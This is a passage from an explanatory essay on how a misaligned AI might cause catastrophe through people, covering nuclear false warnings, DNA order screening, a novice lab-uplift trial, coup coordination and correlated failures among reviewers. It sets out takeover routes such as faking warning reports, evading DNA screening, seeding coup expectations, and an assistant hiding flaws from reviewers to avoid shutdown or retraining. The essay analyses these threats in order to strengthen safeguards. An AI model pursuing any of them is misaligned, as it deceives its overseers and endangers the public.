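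The president might also have very little time. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines in half that. Some analysts estimate that this would leave him less than ten minutes to take in the information, review his options and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

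Officers have to obey a legal order, but they can question whether an order is legal, for instance because the attack would be disproportionate to the threat. The Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. If the president wanted to strike first, with no attack on the way, his advisers might have hours to argue with him. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces the president's authority to ordinary statutes as well as the Constitution, so Congress may be able to change some of it.

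The US president is probably the clearest real example of a person who could cause a catastrophe with a single decision. But an AI would have to make him want a nuclear war or make him believe that one had started. Deceiving him seems easier, because a president who thought missiles were coming could order a launch to defend the country. He would be relying on reports from his commanders and warning systems, and an AI that could falsify enough of those reports might not have to talk to him.

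Convincing a president that Russia was attacking would be very difficult. The president would confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, some of whom might have doubts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the command network for gathering and passing on warnings has about 250 separate systems. A false picture from one of them might not match the others. Some analysts think a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out Russian attack. Others are less confident, because the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War.

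The Soviet Union had false warnings too. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead, though he later admitted he hadn't been certain. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

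Petrov stopped a false alarm from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and a more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on. We can't know whether Petrov prevented a war, since he had no power to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

Petrov's decision shows that one sceptical person can stop a disaster that machines have begun, which is a good reason to keep people in such jobs. It also shows that an AI may not have to persuade anyone to do something terrible, since it would only have to persuade an officer like Petrov to trust a false warning on his screen.

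### Screening orders for DNA

Far more people can work in a biology laboratory than can order a nuclear launch, so the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario looks for its helper there. The helper's materials come from a commercial supplier, which could stop the plan before the helper does anything.

Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. The company could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus, or the instructions for making a toxin. On a Microsoft Research podcast, James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that firms like his check who the customer is and what the DNA would do. He chairs a consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries that develops shared standards for these checks. Another guest, the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian, pointed out that a dangerous biological design is harmless until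 somebody makes it, so production is a good place for a safeguard.

Screening DNA orders is useful against an AI because the check on the DNA doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. An unwitting helper at a real laboratory would probably pass the check on customers, since she has a real job and no bad intentions, but her order should still be rejected if the screening software recognises the DNA as dangerous.

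That software mostly looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. In 2023, a team that included Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. Thousands of rewritten versions got past the screening systems of two major suppliers. The team alerted the industry privately, worked with it on repairs for two years and published the findings in October 2025. In tests, the repaired software caught most, but not all, of the versions that seemed likely to be harmful. The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

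It is encouraging that people trying to protect the public found the gap and largely closed it before announcing it. But this is only modest reassurance about Yudkowsky's scenario, because the repair covers disguised versions of known dangers, whereas his AI invents something that has never existed. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats would have little to compare the invention with.

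As of mid-2026, US law did not require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, describes stricter rules that the White House science office issued in April 2024. Researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed those rules. The rules did not cover customers who paid with private money.

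In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff wrote a letter asking whether a new version existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had not been able to find out either (Legis1, 2026). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the way forward uncertain. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make all suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Without such a law, the safeguard depends largely on companies' willingness to turn down business, and a patient AI could look for a supplier that doesn't check.

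### What laboratory beginners managed with AI's help

A helper who gets the materials may still fail at the laboratory work. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks were stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless virus.

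The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. For each task, they had a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest themselves. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence.

| Share of people completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
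|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. Nine successes are far too few for a precise comparison, so the result is compatible with anything from AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters to AI having multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

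So AI may still help beginners, and some of the trial's other results suggest a small benefit. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

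The models are also out of date. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst AI could do. Many participants didn't make full use of the models they had. Two in five never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. For someone learning to handle cells, a demonstration is easier to follow than written instructions.

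The trial still suggests that an AI would struggle to direct a random beginner through a long procedure. The participants had about 150 hours of laboratory time, unlimited attempts and well-stocked shelves. They also knew what they were trying to achieve, which an unwitting helper might not. If 5% of beginners could finish the sequence, an AI would need 59 of them for a 95% chance that at least one did. Getting that many beginners into proper laboratories for eight weeks would be much harder than emailing them.

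But Yudkowsky's helper has a much easier job. More than half of the people in both groups managed to grow the cells, so a plan that needed only one step of that difficulty could succeed with a beginner. An AI could also hire an experienced technician, who might do the work in an afternoon without finding it unusual. The AI in the trial only answered the questions participants thought to ask, whereas an AI with its own plan could give detailed instructions and ask for photographs at every stage.

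The trial is therefore stronger evidence against plans that leave the helper a lot to do than against plans that leave almost nothing. Plans of the second kind require the AI to have already solved the scientific problem, and a trial of beginners can't test whether it could.

### How a few people take over a country

Laboratory work depends on skill, but plotters can sometimes take over a government in a day by changing what a few hundred officers expect to happen. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied why some coups succeed. He examined 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

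Singh thinks a coup is more like what game theorists call a coordination game than like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in a coordination game, each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, and so has to guess what that will be. Officers don't want to end up on the losing side or start a civil war. Many of those Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

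Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters. Backing the government is worth 10 to him if it wins, backing the plotters is worth 8 if they win, and backing the losing side is worth nothing (the figures are invented). If he thinks the plotters will win with probability q, he does better by joining them when

8q > 10(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 56%. The plotters don't have to change his politics. They only have to convince him that they will probably win, and if enough officers come to believe this, it becomes true.

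That is why plotters so often seize a radio station first and announce that the army has already joined them. According to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, Singh calls this "making a fact". In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes another tactic from the book. The plotters call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer has a reason to think that the rest agree. Davidson believes a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the others preferred the old government, as long as they didn't know this about one another.

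This greatly reduces the persuasion a plot needs. Mercier presents evidence that people resist messages that go against their values, but that resistance offers little protection when the message is only that other people have changed sides. That is a claim about facts, which officers may have no quick way to check. An AI that already summarised their messages and news could make a coup look much further along than it was.

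But the AI would need to start with people who command troops. Coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Singh's explanation is that people are more likely to believe a general who claims to have the army's support. Sutton suggests a simpler one, that generals control more soldiers. On either account, the most useful recruits are a few particular people, each of whom could report the plot. They would also know that they were committing treason, even if they didn't know that an AI was behind it.

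### Why so many coups fail

A claim of victory works only until somebody contradicts it convincingly. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They had much more force than their opponents, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and his allies spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh uses the case to support his theory, because the weaker side won by changing what people expected.

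Orbach, a historian, finds Singh's theory less convincing in other cases. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a television station and announced that they had won, as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan escaped and spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rebels can no longer silence everyone by taking one building. Orbach also doubts that beliefs matter as little as Singh claims. When young officers seized central Tokyo in 1936, some generals seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. His order was decisive because most soldiers considered him divine.

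Sometimes a bluff fails because someone refuses to go along with it. In Ghana in 1967, plotters took control of the broadcasts and confused the high command, but a few loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Singh uses the case to support his theory, but The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty mattered more than messages.

Pew Research Center (2017) counted 328 failed coups in the 177 countries it tracked, and found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far in the 2010s had succeeded. Plotters have done better in Africa since 2020, with 11 successes and five failures by one count. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that the most vulnerable countries are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. Poor countries and those with recent coups are also at greater risk. The countries an AI would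 most want to control, such as the United States and China, are therefore among the hardest to take by coup.

A successful coup also falls far short of a lasting loss of human control over society. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. An AI that helped plotters take power would face the same problem until machines could replace soldiers and officials.

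### When safeguards fail together

Having many safeguards is much less useful if the same thing can defeat them all. Thousands of army officers could resist a coup, but they can all give in within an afternoon if they all believe the same broadcast. DNA screening had a similar weakness. The two suppliers checked their orders separately, but their software looked for the same kind of resemblance to known dangerous proteins, so both missed the same redesigned ones.

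The two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons protects against a disloyal officer, because the second officer is unlikely to be disloyal too. It doesn't protect against a president who orders a launch by mistake, because both officers would see the same genuine order and neither would have separate evidence about why the president gave it.

AI could introduce the same weakness into many institutions at once. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company asks several employees to check a new AI system for dangerous flaws, and they all work from a summary by the same AI assistant. If the system has a serious flaw, there is a 98% chance that the summary mentions it, and each employee then has a 5% chance of missing it. There is a 2% chance that the summary leaves it out, and each employee then has a 90% chance of missing it. Apart from sharing the summary, the employees judge independently.

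| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw, if their errors were unrelated | Chance that all miss it, with the shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 1.2% |

The second reviewer helps a lot, but the next three add very little. A company that knew only each reviewer's error rate would think three reviewers together were about fifty times safer than they are.

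The company would do better to add a third reviewer who reads the original records and never sees the summary. Suppose that, because reading the records is slow and difficult, he misses a flaw one time in five. Although he is a worse reviewer than the other two, adding him cuts the chance that everyone misses the flaw from 1.9% to about 0.4%. A third reviewer with the summary cuts it only to 1.5%. Petrov had a check of this kind, because he could compare the satellites' warning with ground radar, which sunlight on clouds did not affect.

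These figures apply only if the information was left out by accident. But a misaligned AI would have a reason to leave out anything that would lead people to switch it off or retrain it. The company couldn't estimate how often this would happen from the assistant's ordinary mistakes, because an assistant could be accurate for years and mislead its reviewers only once.

Relying on AI doesn't always make people fail together, even when the same developer makes all the systems. The student who warned the myNetwork maintainer checked his suspicions with Claude before the maintainer refused the malicious code, even though the attacker was another Anthropic model. The chatbot had no part in the attack and presumably no reason to hide it. We can't assume the same of an assistant that reviews its own work or shares a goal with the system it is reviewing.

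It is hard to say how often an AI could get past reviewers inside an AI company. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The experts disagreed about how effective persuasion would be and which barriers would hold.

A company can keep some of its reviewers independent without settling that disagreement, but independent review takes time and money. The reviewer who reads the original records will usually be the slowest, and for years he may find nothing that the others missed, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to give him the summary too.
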